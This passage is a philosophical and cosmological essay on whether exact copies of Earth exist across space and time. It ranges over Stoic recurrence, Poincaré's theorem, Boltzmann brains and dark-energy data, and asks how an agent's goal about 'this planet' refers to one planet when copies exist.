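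A finite space would very probably contain copies too, if it were much wider than 10^(10^115) metres. We cannot reach the copies in practice, and perhaps not even in principle. Garriga and Vilenkin thought that people might one day travel to what are now other regions and compare histories. But Tegmark notes that if the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate, the space between the regions will stretch faster than light can cross it, so they will remain separate forever.

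The distances are so large that it makes almost no difference whether they are in metres or light years. Written out, 10^(10^29) is a 1 followed by 10^29 zeros. A light year is about 10^16 metres, so converting from metres to light years removes only 16 of those zeros. Using the width of the observable universe as the unit removes only about 27. Tegmark gives the same figure, 10^(10^115), for the distance to the nearest identical region in metres and in Hubble radii. The physical assumptions matter much more. Rucker, following a later book by Tegmark, starts from 10^118 places for protons where the earlier paper had 10^115, and that change alone multiplies the number of zeros by about a thousand.

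## Copies that come back in time

Copies of Earth could be separated by time as well as by space. If the world ever returned to a state it had been in before, a later Earth would match this one, even if the universe never contained two such planets at once. The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, believed that this happens over and over.

### The returning Socrates

In Stoic physics a divine fire pervades the world and orders everything in it. At long intervals the whole world turns back into this fire, and a new world forms out of it. Each new world runs exactly as the last one did, because the same divine reason orders it and has no cause to act differently. Nemesius, a bishop who described the doctrine around AD 400, writes that according to the Stoics, Socrates and Plato will live again among the same friends and fellow citizens, and every city, village and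 field will come back, down to the smallest detail and without end.

The Stoics disagreed about who this later Socrates would be. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, reports that Chrysippus, the school's most important thinker, expected the very same man to exist again. Origen, a Christian writer of the third century, reports a version in which Socrates does not return, but someone indistinguishable from him marries a woman indistinguishable from Xanthippe and faces accusers indistinguishable from Anytus and Meletus. Origen says other Stoics allowed very slight differences between one world and the next. Almost everything Chrysippus wrote is lost, and neither Alexander nor Origen was a Stoic, so modern readers have to reconstruct the reasons for each view.

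Chrysippus's reason probably came from the Stoic theory that each individual has a quality nothing else shares. If having a certain quality makes a man Socrates, then a later man who has it is Socrates. If the later man were someone else exactly like Socrates, two things would share all their qualities, which the theory forbids. Lucullus used this theory against the sceptics to argue that other worlds contain no exact doubles, but it also commits a Stoic to saying that Socrates himself comes back.

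Lucullus's point about the twins does not settle this case, because the Servilii were alive at the same time and the earlier and later Socrates never are. A watch that is taken apart and reassembled is the same watch, even though there was no watch in between. The later Socrates might be the same man for a similar reason, since the Stoic fire contains all the matter of the old world. But this comparison works only if there is a single candidate. If a later world contained two men exactly like Socrates, they could not both be him, and neither would have the better claim. The Stoics could rule this out because they thought that worlds come one at a time and never contain two things exactly alike. An infinite space full of copies would always contain more than one candidate.

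Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, also denies that a later duplicate of you would be you. Most philosophers of personal identity say this about a duplicate on a distant planet, and he thinks a duplicate in the distant future is a similar case, especially if it arose by chance and had no special causal connection to you. The Stoics' Socrates would have such a connection to the earlier Socrates, since each of their worlds develops out of the one before. Their claim that the same man returns is therefore easier to defend than the same claim about a duplicate that arose by chance.

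### Nietzsche's argument and Simmel's wheels

Nietzsche revived the idea of return in *The Gay Science* (1882). In section 341, a demon tells the reader that this life will come again innumerable times, with every pain and joy in the same order, and even the same spider and moonlight between the trees. Nietzsche asks whether the reader would curse the demon or welcome the news, but gives no reason to think the news is true. Knobe and colleagues point out that Nietzsche's published works never present the doctrine in his own words. Some scholars, such as Arthur Danto, read the doctrine as a literal claim about the universe, while others, such as Alexander Nehamas, read it as a way of thinking about how to live.

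Nietzsche did argue for the literal claim in his notebooks. In a note from 1888, which his editors later printed in *The Will to Power*, he assumes that the world contains a definite quantity of force and a definite number of centres of force. He infers that it can pass through only a calculable number of combinations, so in infinite time every combination must occur infinitely often. Since each combination determines the ones that follow it, the whole series repeats identically forever.

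If a world has only N possible states and each state fixes the next, some state must occur twice within N steps, and the same sequence then repeats forever. The repeating sequence need not include every state, or even the one the world started in. For example, a world with four states could go from 1 to 2 to 3, then back to 2, and alternate between 2 and 3 forever, so state 1 would never return and state 4 would never occur. To guarantee that the starting state returns, the laws must also be reversible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state.

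In *Schopenhauer and Nietzsche* (1907), the sociologist and philosopher Georg Simmel attacked the premise that there are finitely many combinations. He imagined three wheels of equal size, A, B and C, turning on one axle, each with a mark on its rim. The marks start in line. Wheel B turns twice as fast as A, so their marks line up only when A has completed a whole number of turns. Wheel C turns 1/π times as fast as A, so after k turns of A it has made k/π turns, which is never a whole number because π is not a ratio of whole numbers. The three marks therefore never line up again. Simmel's world never repeats, even though it has only three parts, a fixed amount of motion and infinite time.

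The marks do come close to lining up. After 22 turns of A, wheel C has made about 7.003 turns and its mark is one degree out. After 355 turns of A, C has made 113.00001, and its mark is less than a hundredth of a degree out. Anyone who waits long enough will see the marks line up as closely as they like.

### Poincaré, Zermelo and Boltzmann

The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already proved in 1890 that near return of this kind is very general. In his theorem, each possible state of a mechanical system, meaning the position and momentum of every particle, is a point in a space of states. The system must be *bounded*, so that the states it can reach fill only a finite volume, as they do for a gas in a sealed box. Its laws must also be *measure-preserving*, meaning that any group of states keeps the same volume as the system evolves, even if its shape changes. Under these conditions, a system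 starting in almost any state returns infinitely often to within any chosen margin of that state.

The proof starts with any small group of states and the set B of its members that never come back to the group. If B after ten seconds shared a state with B after three, then running both back by three seconds, B after seven seconds would share a state with B itself. A member of B would then have come back to the group, which contradicts the definition of B. The same argument applies to any two times, so the positions of B at successive seconds never overlap. There are infinitely many of these positions, all with the same volume, and they fit into a finite total volume only if each has volume zero.

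The theorem needs both conditions. A gas that escapes into endless empty space need never reassemble. A pendulum with friction comes to rest from many different starting points, so a large group of states shrinks towards a single one, and the swing does not return. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a near return, as with Simmel's wheels. But this is enough for exact copies in the physicists' sense, since a close enough return produces the same coarse-grained history.

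Poincaré saw that his theorem was awkward for the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never decreases, which is why a warm drink cools and never reheats itself by drawing heat from the room. But if molecules obey mechanics, the heat must eventually flow back. Poincaré remarked that one needs only "a little patience" to see this happen. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) describes how the young mathematician Ernst Zermelo turned the remark into an objection. Zermelo held that the second law is absolute. Since a mechanical system would have to return to its earlier, lower entropy, he concluded that mechanics cannot explain heat.

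Ludwig Boltzmann, who had done most to develop the mechanical theory, answered that the second law is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. Molecules have vastly more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, so an ordered system will almost certainly become less ordered. Entropy can fall by chance, but the probability of a fall of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so a fall in anything large enough to see is negligibly likely. Return times grow exponentially with the system's maximum entropy, so the recurrences Zermelo raised are real, but nobody will witness one. This is now the standard view.

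It still doesn't explain why our surroundings are so ordered now. Boltzmann suggested that the universe, or a large part of it around us, might have started in a very improbable state. He also suggested that the universe might be infinitely old and almost everywhere in equilibrium, with rare regions about the size of our galaxy temporarily leaving it. We would be living in one of these regions. He credited this idea to his former assistant, Dr Schuetz.

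In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington found a flaw in the second suggestion. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so someone living in a fluctuation should expect it to be no larger than their existence requires. Richard Feynman added that if we lived in one, we should find disorder whenever we looked at a part of the world we had not seen before. Instead we keep finding more order, in distant galaxies as well as nearby ones. Any later copies of Earth may be chance fluctuations, but this Earth very probably isn't one.

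### Return under constant dark energy

Poincaré's theorem does not obviously apply to our universe, which is expanding and may be infinite. In 2002, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* that dark energy, which is speeding up the expansion, could make something like the theorem apply anyway.

If dark energy has the same density forever, the expansion eventually carries every distant galaxy past a horizon from beyond which no light can reach us. Dyson and colleagues treat the region inside this horizon as a sealed box. Its entropy is the maximum for a boundary of that area, about 10^122 (they use 10^120). Finite entropy implies that the box has discrete energy levels, with only finitely many below any given energy.

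A quantum version of Poincaré's theorem applies to such a system. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, and the phase of each level's part rotates at a rate proportional to that level's energy. The universe inside the horizon would then resemble a very large set of Simmel's wheels, and its state would come back arbitrarily close to any earlier one. The theorem would fail if the energies formed a continuum, just as the classical theorem fails for a gas with unlimited room.

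The time needed is about e^(10^122) seconds, so long that, as with Tegmark's distances, the unit hardly matters. Dyson and colleagues compare the process to gas molecules that start in one corner of a box. As the molecules spread out, eddies and even living things can form, until the gas becomes uniform and all structure disappears. After an enormous wait, the molecules gather in the corner again and the process restarts from slightly different initial conditions. The corner corresponds to the low-entropy state in which inflation began.

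Dyson and colleagues saw this result as a problem. By their estimate, about e^(10^100) microscopic states look just like the present observable universe, but only about e^(10^10) of these could have developed from an inflationary beginning. In an endless series of returns, nearly all the worlds like ours would therefore have arisen through a long run of freak coincidences instead. Habitable worlds that differed from ours would be more common still. Many would have the usual chemical elements and a background radiation at 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7, although in an ordinary history that much heat would have destroyed the elements' nuclei.

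The prediction follows from three assumptions: dark energy is a true constant, the region inside the horizon is a complete system in itself, and its laws preserve information. Dyson and colleagues thought the first was perhaps the one to give up.

Others have used similar assumptions and reached different conclusions. Goheer, Kleban and Susskind, in *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*, argue that a period of constant dark energy cannot last longer than its return time, so it might end before anything comes back. *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* describes a model in which some states from our past recur but our history never does, because the law governing the early universe changed with time, while the law governing the late universe is constant. An arrangement of matter might then return without the events that led up to it here.

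#### A universe that settles down

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, question whether the late universe fluctuates at all. When physicists describe empty space as seething with activity, they usually mean what a detector would register if one were there. A detector is an ordered object, far from equilibrium, and as the universe empties no detectors will be left. The quantum state of the region then becomes stationary, meaning that nothing about it changes with time. Boddy and colleagues conclude that no galaxies, brains or planets ever form in such a state.

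Whether the universe becomes permanently quiet depends on how many states it can move through. If the region inside the horizon belongs to a larger system with infinitely many states, disturbances leave through the horizon and never come back, so the region can produce only a small number of fluctuations before it becomes quiet. If the region is a closed system with finitely many states, the horizon absorbs disturbances and eventually returns them, and the recurrences happen as Dyson and colleagues described. The two groups agree about the closed case and disagree mainly about whether it describes our universe.

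An infinite number of states could remove later copies of Earth and also weaken one of the arguments for distant ones. Garriga and Vilenkin's argument would still hold if our own region stopped fluctuating, because a region can have finitely many distinguishable states, as they assume, and still be part of an infinite system. But some models of eternal inflation need upward fluctuations in energy to keep inflation going. Without those fluctuations, Boddy and colleagues expect eternal inflation to be much less common than physicists often suppose.

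The result depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Boddy and colleagues adopt the view that the quantum state is all there is and never collapses. In theories like David Bohm's, particles also have definite positions, and laws govern how they move. According to *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015), each such theory gives a clear answer about whether brains form by chance in the late universe. Other interpretations may leave the question open.

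### Is dark energy constant?

Observations can test the assumption that dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is always −1 if dark energy is constant. To test for change, they usually fit the formula w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy would give w0 = −1 and wa = 0.

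In March 2025, *DESI DR2 Results II* reported that data from the DESI galaxy survey departed from these values by only 1.7 standard deviations on their own, and by 3.1 when combined with the cosmic microwave background. Adding exploding stars gave a figure between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue of explosions. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrections raised the lowest of these figures and lowered the highest, both to about 3.2. Its combined set of 2,884 explosions gives 3.3, with w0 about −0.86 and wa about −0.60. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) groups DESI's galaxies in three ways and reports figures between 3.2 and 3.4.

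If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a departure of at least three standard deviations about once in 370 tries. Physicists generally wait for five before they claim a discovery, and Camilleri and colleagues find only weak support for change when they use a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for its extra adjustable numbers. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) still finds a departure of 2.6 standard deviations after leaving out the exploding stars, so an error in calibrating their brightness could not explain all the evidence for change. But the best fits have w below −1 in the past and above it now, and the simplest kinds of changing dark energy cannot cross −1. The evidence is worth taking seriously, but it isn't yet strong enough to abandon the constant. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*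 gives 2027 as the expected date for the analysis of DESI's full five years of data.

Even a firm discovery that dark energy is changing would not settle whether the universe returns. With the values of Camilleri and colleagues, the formula gives w of about −0.26 when the universe is twice its present size, which is too weak to speed up the expansion. But the formula is a straight line fitted to the past, so it is unreliable far into the future. If dark energy fades to nothing, the horizon grows without limit, and the bound on entropy that forces a return disappears. If it settles at a lower constant value, the entropy is larger but still finite, and the return takes longer. The universe might instead collapse, though Schilling (2026) calls this possibility remote in *Dark energy could be fading*. No measurement could show that dark energy will stay constant for e^(10^122) years.

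Knobe and colleagues note that if dark energy vanished over time, there would be no limit to how far people could travel. They might then also reach copies elsewhere in space.

### Copies that form by chance

Under constant dark energy, matter could come together by chance into a copy of Earth without a new big bang. This is far less improbable than a return of the whole universe. Carroll illustrates the odds with a brain, treating the late universe as a thin gas barely above absolute zero. Making an object uses up thermal particles in proportion to its mass, and each one used lowers the entropy by about one unit. A functioning brain needs at least a gram or so of matter, and forming it lowers the entropy by about 10^66, so the chance is about e^(−10^66).

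By the same calculation, a fluctuation that produced Earth, which has about 6 × 10^27 times the mass of that minimal brain, would lower entropy by between 10^93 and 10^94 units. One that produced Earth and the sun together would lower it by about 10^99. These numbers are tiny beside 10^122, so such fluctuations would happen an enormous number of times before the universe as a whole returned. Schwitzgebel expects whole galaxies to form this way, with every particle within a trillionth of a proton's radius of its counterpart here, a far closer match than the physicists' records require.

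A planet that formed like this would match ours at one moment but would not share its history. It would have fossils of animals that had never lived, and its people would remember childhoods that had not happened. Without a sun, it would soon freeze. An endless series of fluctuations would also produce infinitely many copies with the right history, but these would be vastly rarer.

Brains would form much more often than planets, which creates the problem of *Boltzmann brains*, observers that arise by chance from a system in equilibrium. Carroll compares two universes of the same size, one that lasts about as long as ours has so far and one that lasts for e^(10^122) seconds. Each contains at most about 10^124 ordinary observers, even with a very generous allowance for simulated ones. The short-lived universe has practically no Boltzmann brains, while the long-lived one has about e^(10^122),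 so almost every observer in its history would have formed by chance.

Many physicists regard a theory with this consequence as defective. The usual objection is that if the theory were true, we should expect to be such brains, and we are not. Carroll thinks this is too quick, because some fluctuations are locally identical to ordinary observers and would have the same reasons to think themselves ordinary. His own objection is that such a theory undermines the evidence for it. Suppose a physicist accepts a theory on which nearly everyone with exactly her memories formed by chance. Then her memories of telescopes and laboratories are almost certainly accidental and are no evidence about the universe. But those memories were her only reason to accept the theory. Carroll calls such a theory *cognitively unstable*, because it cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

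The theory could still be true, but nobody would then have good grounds to believe it. The argument therefore gives us a reason to prefer theories in which ordinary observers are the majority, and there are several. Dark energy might not last, the universe might settle down as Boddy and colleagues propose, or, as Schwitzgebel suggests, new periods of inflation might produce galaxies fast enough for ordinary observers to outnumber accidental ones. The last of these leaves plenty of room for later copies, most of which would have real histories.

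### A line of cycles or a closed circle

The recurrences discussed so far happen one after another, so a later Earth is a different stretch of history from this one. But if everything comes back exactly the same, there may be no later Earth. Eudemus, a pupil of Aristotle, raised this point about the Pythagoreans, who also believed in return. He told his audience that if the same things recur, he will be talking to them again, staff in hand, as they sit there, and it is reasonable to say that the time will be the same too. Aristotle's school held that time is a measure of change, so if all the changes and their order are the same, nothing marks one occasion as later than the other.

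If time is a closed circle, going far enough into the future leads back to the present. There would be only one Earth and one Socrates, and each event would happen once, just as a clock face has only one noon however many times a finger goes round it. Someone could say that Socrates "will" drink the hemlock again, but this would be the same event that lies in our past. In 1949 Kurt Gödel showed that general relativity allows closed paths through time in some model universes, but Schwitzgebel says there is no evidence that we live in a closed loop.

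Circular time is harder to distinguish from linear time in which exactly identical cycles follow one another without beginning or end. Each cycle shares every feature with the next, including what comes before and after it. Leibniz held that two things cannot share all their features. If he was right, the cycles are all the same cycle, and time is circular. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black replied by imagining a universe that contains only two exactly similar iron spheres, a mile apart. There seem to be two spheres, although every description that fits one also fits the other. Ian Hacking answered in 1975 that the same facts could describe a single sphere in a curved space, a mile away from itself. The same dispute arises over cycles of time, and no observation could settle it.

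The question mostly does not arise in modern physics because the returns it describes are not exact. In Dyson and colleagues' account, each return differs from the last in its microscopic details, so the cycles are distinct and follow one another in time. Two cycles could still contain exact copies of Earth, since the physicists' records leave out microscopic details.

An agent who wants to keep this planet habitable should care whether time is a line or a circle. On a line, a barren Earth might be followed by another that does better, and the agent has to decide whether that one counts. If time is a circle, there is no other Earth, so the green Earth that lies "ahead" of a barren one is the same one the agent remembers, and its good years are already in the total.

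### Later copies that our acts affect

We can't influence a copy far away in space, but Schwitzgebel argues that we may be able to influence one far in the future. He also argues that almost everything we do causes almost every kind of event. He and Jacob Barandes have defended the physics behind this claim.

In his example, someone raises a hand, which moves air molecules and reflects light that would otherwise have struck the wall. Some of the light escapes through an open window into space, where a black hole might absorb it and then bend passing light slightly differently. Each change leads to others. After an extremely long time, one altered particle of light reaches a telescope in some future galaxy and triggers an alert. A scientist there writes a paper and wins a prize, and as a result different children are born. The chance of this in any one place is tiny, but with infinite time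 it happens somewhere. The same is true of any other event with a chance above zero, including the survival or ruin of a planet exactly like ours.

Schwitzgebel uses "cause" in a weak sense. An unbroken physical chain runs from the hand to the prize, and without the hand that scientist would not have won it at that time and place. But the chain passes through a great many chance events, and nobody intended the result or could have predicted it.

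The argument also assumes that time goes on forever and that new galaxies keep forming. According to Boddy and colleagues, new galaxies do not keep forming, so the effects would have nothing to reach. The chance of an encounter also must not shrink too quickly, or there would be only finitely many encounters, as with the row of coins whose odds kept getting worse. If dark energy is constant, that chance would shrink very quickly for light that has left our galaxy, because the expansion keeps emptying the space in front of it.

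Finally, Schwitzgebel's conclusion requires that the effects not disappear. He contrasts his picture with an "Erasure Cosmology", in which a collapse and a new big bang come out exactly the same whether or not the hand went up. This can't happen in a closed system under the reversible laws behind Poincaré's theorem, because two different states never evolve into the same one. So in the sealed box of Dyson and colleagues, raising a hand makes some difference to every later age. If the region is open, the difference can leave through the horizon and never return. Inflation would also come close to erasing it by stretching what was there before until almost nothing remains, and Knobe and colleagues say that the state of a region when inflation ends does not depend on how long it had been inflating. Schwitzgebel's conclusion is therefore most secure if our region is closed and has finitely many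 states, which is also the case in which chance-formed brains are hardest to avoid.

If it is, an agent choosing between a seed store and an asteroid defence affects infinitely many later Earths whichever it buys. Either purchase changes which of them flourish and which fail. Schwitzgebel accepts that nobody can reasonably expect to improve the overall balance this way. The agent can foresee what the seed store will do for this planet over the next thousand years, but it has no reason to prefer either purchase for the sake of the later planets.

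## How a goal picks out "this planet" when there are copies

An agent can buy the asteroid defence for the sake of this Earth even if it has no idea which later Earths its purchases will help, as long as its goal is about this one. Whether the goal is about this Earth depends on how the agent singles out the planet. The agent could use a description, such as "the third planet from a yellow star, with one large moon and these coastlines". It could use a name or a memory that leads back to the planet through a chain of causes. Or it could use its own position, and mean whichever planet it is standing on. If there is only one Earth, all three pick out the same planet.

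### Description, causal tie and position

Suppose a foundation's founders wrote a long description of Earth into its charter and asked it to keep the planet of that description habitable. If Earth has exact copies, infinitely many planets fit. According to the philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, someone thinks of a thing under a description only if nothing else in the world fits it. By that standard the foundation's goal picks out no planet, much as "my brother" picks out nobody when the speaker has three. On a looser reading, the goal covers any planet that fits, or all of them.

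A name works differently, because the agent learned "Earth" from people who lived on this planet, and they learned it from others who lived here. The agent's memories of rivers and harvests also come from this planet. No distant copy contributed to the name or the memories. Lewis calls this relation *acquaintance*. On his account, someone is acquainted with a thing if their states depend extensively on its states, in a way suited to carrying reliable information. People are acquainted with their friends, the famous dead, authors they have read and the driver of the car ahead. Even if their information about such a person is badly wrong, their thoughts are still about that person.

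No light has reached us from the nearest exact copy of Earth, so we are not acquainted with it. We can describe it as "the nearest exact copy", but Lewis would compare that description to "the shortest spy". Anyone who thinks there are spies can conclude that the shortest spy is a spy without suspecting anyone in particular.

Later copies are a harder case, because Schwitzgebel's chain of causes might connect them to us. But that would not make us acquainted with them, because their states would depend on ours, not the other way around. An earlier Earth in a recurring universe could have influenced us, but Lewis also explains why influence is not enough for acquaintance. He imagines a stranger whose germs he has often caught and whose driving has made Lewis late for important appointments. Lewis's life would have been very different without this man, but Lewis still has no beliefs about him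 in particular, because nothing that reached Lewis carried information about who the man was.

An agent can pick out its planet by position even if the planet has no history. On a planet that formed by chance a moment ago, people's memories would not trace back to real events, and their name for the planet would not trace back to any earlier use, but they could still say "here" and mean the ground under them. However, a goal that depends only on position refers to a different planet when the agent moves to one. If an agent wants to keep habitable whatever planet it is on, and it emigrates to Mars, its goal is now about Mars, even though its memories and the name "Earth" still trace back to Earth.

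The causal tie also depends on position. Each copy of the agent has names and memories that lead to a different planet, and the chain that leads to this planet is the one that ends in this agent. In *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation* (1983), Lewis argues that to identify things across possibilities by someone's acquaintance with them, we must first identify that person, and that neither acquaintance nor description can do this. Bayne's *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (2005) sets out a related worry of P. F. Strawson's: however much detail a speaker gives about something out of sight, a duplicate elsewhere might fit the description equally well. To rule out the duplicate, the speaker has to link the description to something he can point at, as in "the planet that this river runs through".

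### What a row of coins shows about descriptions

Strawson worried that a duplicate might exist. In a random infinite universe, we can prove that one almost certainly does, for any finite description. The row of fair coins is enough for the proof if it runs forever in both directions. (In a row with a first coin, "the fifth coin from the end" would fit only one place.) The agent stands at one coin, and a description of its place lists the coins around it.

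If the description covers the agent's own coin and the 20 on each side, it specifies 41 coins. A given place has only about a 1 in 2.2 trillion chance of matching it, but the pattern, like any finite pattern, occurs infinitely often with probability 1.

With probability 1, every list fails, without exception. There are finitely many patterns for any given number of coins, so we can number all the finite patterns 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each pattern has probability zero of turning up only finitely often. The probability that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is zero.

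A longer description does help over a limited distance, because each extra coin doubles the average distance between matches. A list of 41 coins would very probably be unique among a billion neighbouring places. But an agent that asks for "the only such place within a billion coins of here" is again relying on its own position.

A cleverer description might refer to the whole row instead of listing part of it, such as "the middle of the longest run of heads", but that fails because runs of every length occur and none is the longest. Any other rule that picks at most one coin and doesn't mention a particular coin by position fails too. The row has the same odds seen from every coin, so the rule must have the same chance, p, of picking each one. These chances can add up to at most 1 because the rule never picks two coins. Infinitely many copies of p add up to more than 1 unless p is zero, so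 with probability 1 the rule picks nothing. Sentences are finite strings of letters, so we can number them too, and with probability 1 no sentence of this kind picks out a single coin. The proof doesn't cover a universe that has a centre or an edge, or one whose laws allow some object to exist only once. The infinite space that the cosmologists argue for has no centre or edge, and they give no reason to expect an object that exists only once.

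#### The complete description

A complete description lists every coin in the row, with its distance and direction from the agent. For it to also fit the place d coins to the right, every coin would have to match the coin d places further along. The agent's own coin would have to match the one at d, which would have to match the one at 2d, and so on. The chance that the first ten of these matches all occur is 1 in 1,024, the chance for the first twenty is less than one in a million, and the chance for all of them is zero. The same is true for every distance to the right or left, and because the distances can be numbered, their chances add up to zero. So with probability 1, the complete description fits only the agent's place.

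This is consistent with the proof about rules, which concerned descriptions fixed in advance. If someone wrote out an infinite list of heads and tails before the coins landed, then with probability 1 it would not match the row anywhere. The complete description fits because the agent reads it off from its own location.

If regions of space are like the coins, Earth has a description that no copy shares, because even a planet whose surroundings match ours as far as our telescopes can see will have different surroundings somewhere further out. The agent can't use that description, because it would need infinitely many facts about regions whose light has not arrived, and the agent can hold only finite descriptions.

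#### The periodic exception

If the row repeats head, head, tail without end instead of being random, the view from the first coin of every group is the same, however far anyone looks. The complete description therefore fits every third place. Repeating rows are the only exceptions because, by the step about matching coins, the description fits a place d coins away exactly when the whole row repeats every d coins.

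Vilenkin's universe of one galaxy repeated endlessly would be periodic in this way if the galaxies were exact copies and evenly spaced. No description, however long, would fit just one of them. A follower of Leibniz would add that there is only one galaxy, in a space that joins up with itself. The same dispute arises over whether repeating time is a line or a circle. But the lack of a unique description would make little difference to the agent's choices there. Copies in a periodic universe never diverge, so if this planet stays habitable, they all do. An agent concerned with this planet and an agent concerned with every copy would therefore always agree on which outcome was good.

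### The same words on different planets

In a random universe the copies diverge, so it matters that position and causal ties still pick out one planet. They do because each copy of the agent uses the same words to refer to its own planet. The idea that exactly similar speakers can refer to different things comes from a thought experiment in Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where the seas hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water, and that people call "water", but that has a complicated chemical formula he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, an English speaker on Earth named Oscar could have had a double there with all the same thoughts and feelings. According to Putnam, Oscar's word "water" still applied to H2O and his double's to XYZ, so the thoughts in a speaker's head do not settle what he is talking about.

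Twin Earth isn't an exact copy of Earth, because its seas contain a different liquid, while an exact copy's seas would contain H2O. Putnam holds that something is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff we point at and call "water", so the copy's seas would contain water in our sense of the word. Although "water" is causally tied to samples here, it applies to every copy of them because it is a word for a kind of stuff, whereas "Earth" is a name for one planet. A causal tie therefore keeps the agent's goal local only if the agent wants the particular thing it is tied to, and not anything of the same kind.

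Words such as "I", "here" and "this" do not raise the question of kinds. Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) describes identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whom experimenters raise under exactly matching conditions, making small corrections to their brains whenever they start to differ. Each twin sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was", but only Castor is right. Their states of mind are the same, but they believe different things, because "I" refers to whichever twin is thinking it.

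Many philosophers follow Kaplan in giving words like "this" and "here" two sorts of meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* calls character and content. The character of "here" is the rule that it refers to the speaker's place, and this rule is the same for everyone. Its content is the place itself, which varies with the speaker. The agent and its copies therefore hold a goal with one character and infinitely many contents.

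Kaplan borrows an example from John Perry to show why both character and content matter. If you and I each believe "a bear is about to attack me", we both roll up in a ball and keep still. If we both believe that the bear is about to attack me, I roll up and you run for help. People whose beliefs share a character therefore act alike, while those whose beliefs share only a content may have to act differently. The agent and its exact copy, each thinking "this planet needs a seed store", will both start building, but on different planets, so their projects are separate.

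#### Scoring a place in a world

The agent's utility function was supposed to give each possible outcome a number, but an outcome that contains many Earths has no single number if the goal is about "this planet". Lewis discusses W. V. Quine's example of a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. A philosopher might describe what the cat wants as the set of possible worlds in which it is on the roof. But some worlds contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, and such a world seems to belong both to what the cat wants and to what it fears.

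Quine suggested using *centred worlds*, though he did not finally adopt the idea. A centred world is a possible world with one point marked. The cat wants the centred worlds where the mark is on a cat on a roof, and fears those where it is on a cat in the dog's jaws. No centred world is in both sets, even if both sets contain the same possible world with different marks. Lewis prefers to mark an inhabitant instead of a point, because two things might occupy the same place at the same time.

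Let w be a world and x an inhabitant of it at noon today. The agent's rule for the planet is U(w, x) = 1 if the planet x is standing on can still support human life in a thousand years, and 0 otherwise. If w contains the two planets that matched until one developed an unstoppable wheat disease, with agent a on the diseased planet and b on the other, then U(w, a) = 0 and U(w, b) = 1. The rule gives no score to w itself. Lewis says that very little else in decision theory has to change. The agent assigns probabilities to pairs (w, x) instead of to worlds, and weights the scores by those probabilities as before.

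According to Ninan's *Self-Location and Other-Location*, Robert Stalnaker, who had done the most to develop the rival account using ordinary possible worlds, later accepted a modified version of this one.

### The jogger and the father

Knobe and colleagues use these distinctions to answer a gloomy argument. If infinitely many good events and infinitely many bad ones will happen whatever anyone does, it seems not to matter which a particular person brings about. They reply that it depends on what the person cares about, and they consider several kinds of concern.

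Concern for oneself is one example. A woman wants to go jogging, and cosmologists tell her that there are infinitely many people exactly like her, and that infinitely many of them will go jogging and infinitely many will not, whatever she decides. The news may leave her unmoved, because she wanted to go jogging herself, rather than for people of her type to go. Her goal gets its object from her own position.

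A father whose daughter is crying will run to comfort her even if he accepts that infinitely many girls exactly like her are crying for the same reason. Knobe and colleagues expect that he will not feel frustrated at helping only one of infinitely many girls, because his own daughter matters to him in a way that no other girl can. They say the same about people who value the particular people and institutions now on Earth and therefore fear the destruction of our civilization.

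They contrast both cases with caring about a kind of thing, as when the donor wants more goldfinches, where copies do make a difference.

The claim about the jogger is close to true by definition, since her wish is that she herself should jog. The claim about the father depends on a prediction of how a loving parent would feel. It is probably right for most parents, but Blanqui consoled himself with doubles who still enjoy the company of people he had lost. A father who felt as Blanqui did might find some comfort in the girls who had stopped crying. Knobe and colleagues establish that copies don't undermine goals about oneself or about a particular thing. We can't learn from cosmology whether somebody's goal is of that sort, because that depends on the person.

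One way to find out what a goal refers to is to imagine a swap. Suppose, impossibly, that someone replaced the father's daughter overnight with an exact copy. In the morning he would point at the girl in the bed and say "my daughter". He would be pointing at the new girl, but his memories would be of the original. If he would be horrified to learn of the swap, he cares about the particular girl he shares a past with, and if he would not mind, any girl exactly like her would do. An agent can ask itself the same question about Earth and a perfect replacement, though it may not know the answer right away.

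In *Every History*, Knutzen agrees that personal concerns survive, but he points out that general moral principles, unlike the concerns of the jogger and the father, have no built-in object. If nothing we do can change the value of an infinite universe as a whole, we cannot follow an instruction to promote value. He therefore restricts the instruction to "Promote value around here!", where "here" could extend to everything we could ever affect.

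Knutzen's own writing shows how easily a name can stop referring to a single thing. In his example of helping a woman named Ayumi, he notes that his names and pronouns sometimes refer indiscriminately to a person and all of that person's duplicates. If someone used "Earth" this way, it would name a type of planet, and a goal about Earth would cover the copies. He also says that in such a universe our choices are "self-locating rather than world-determining". All the histories exist anyway, and a choice only places us among those in which someone made it. That might dismay someone who wanted to improve the universe, but an agent concerned with this planet only wanted to be on a planet that stays habitable. Knutzen says of Ayumi that she would be worse off if you had not helped her.

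### If the agent cannot tell which copy it is

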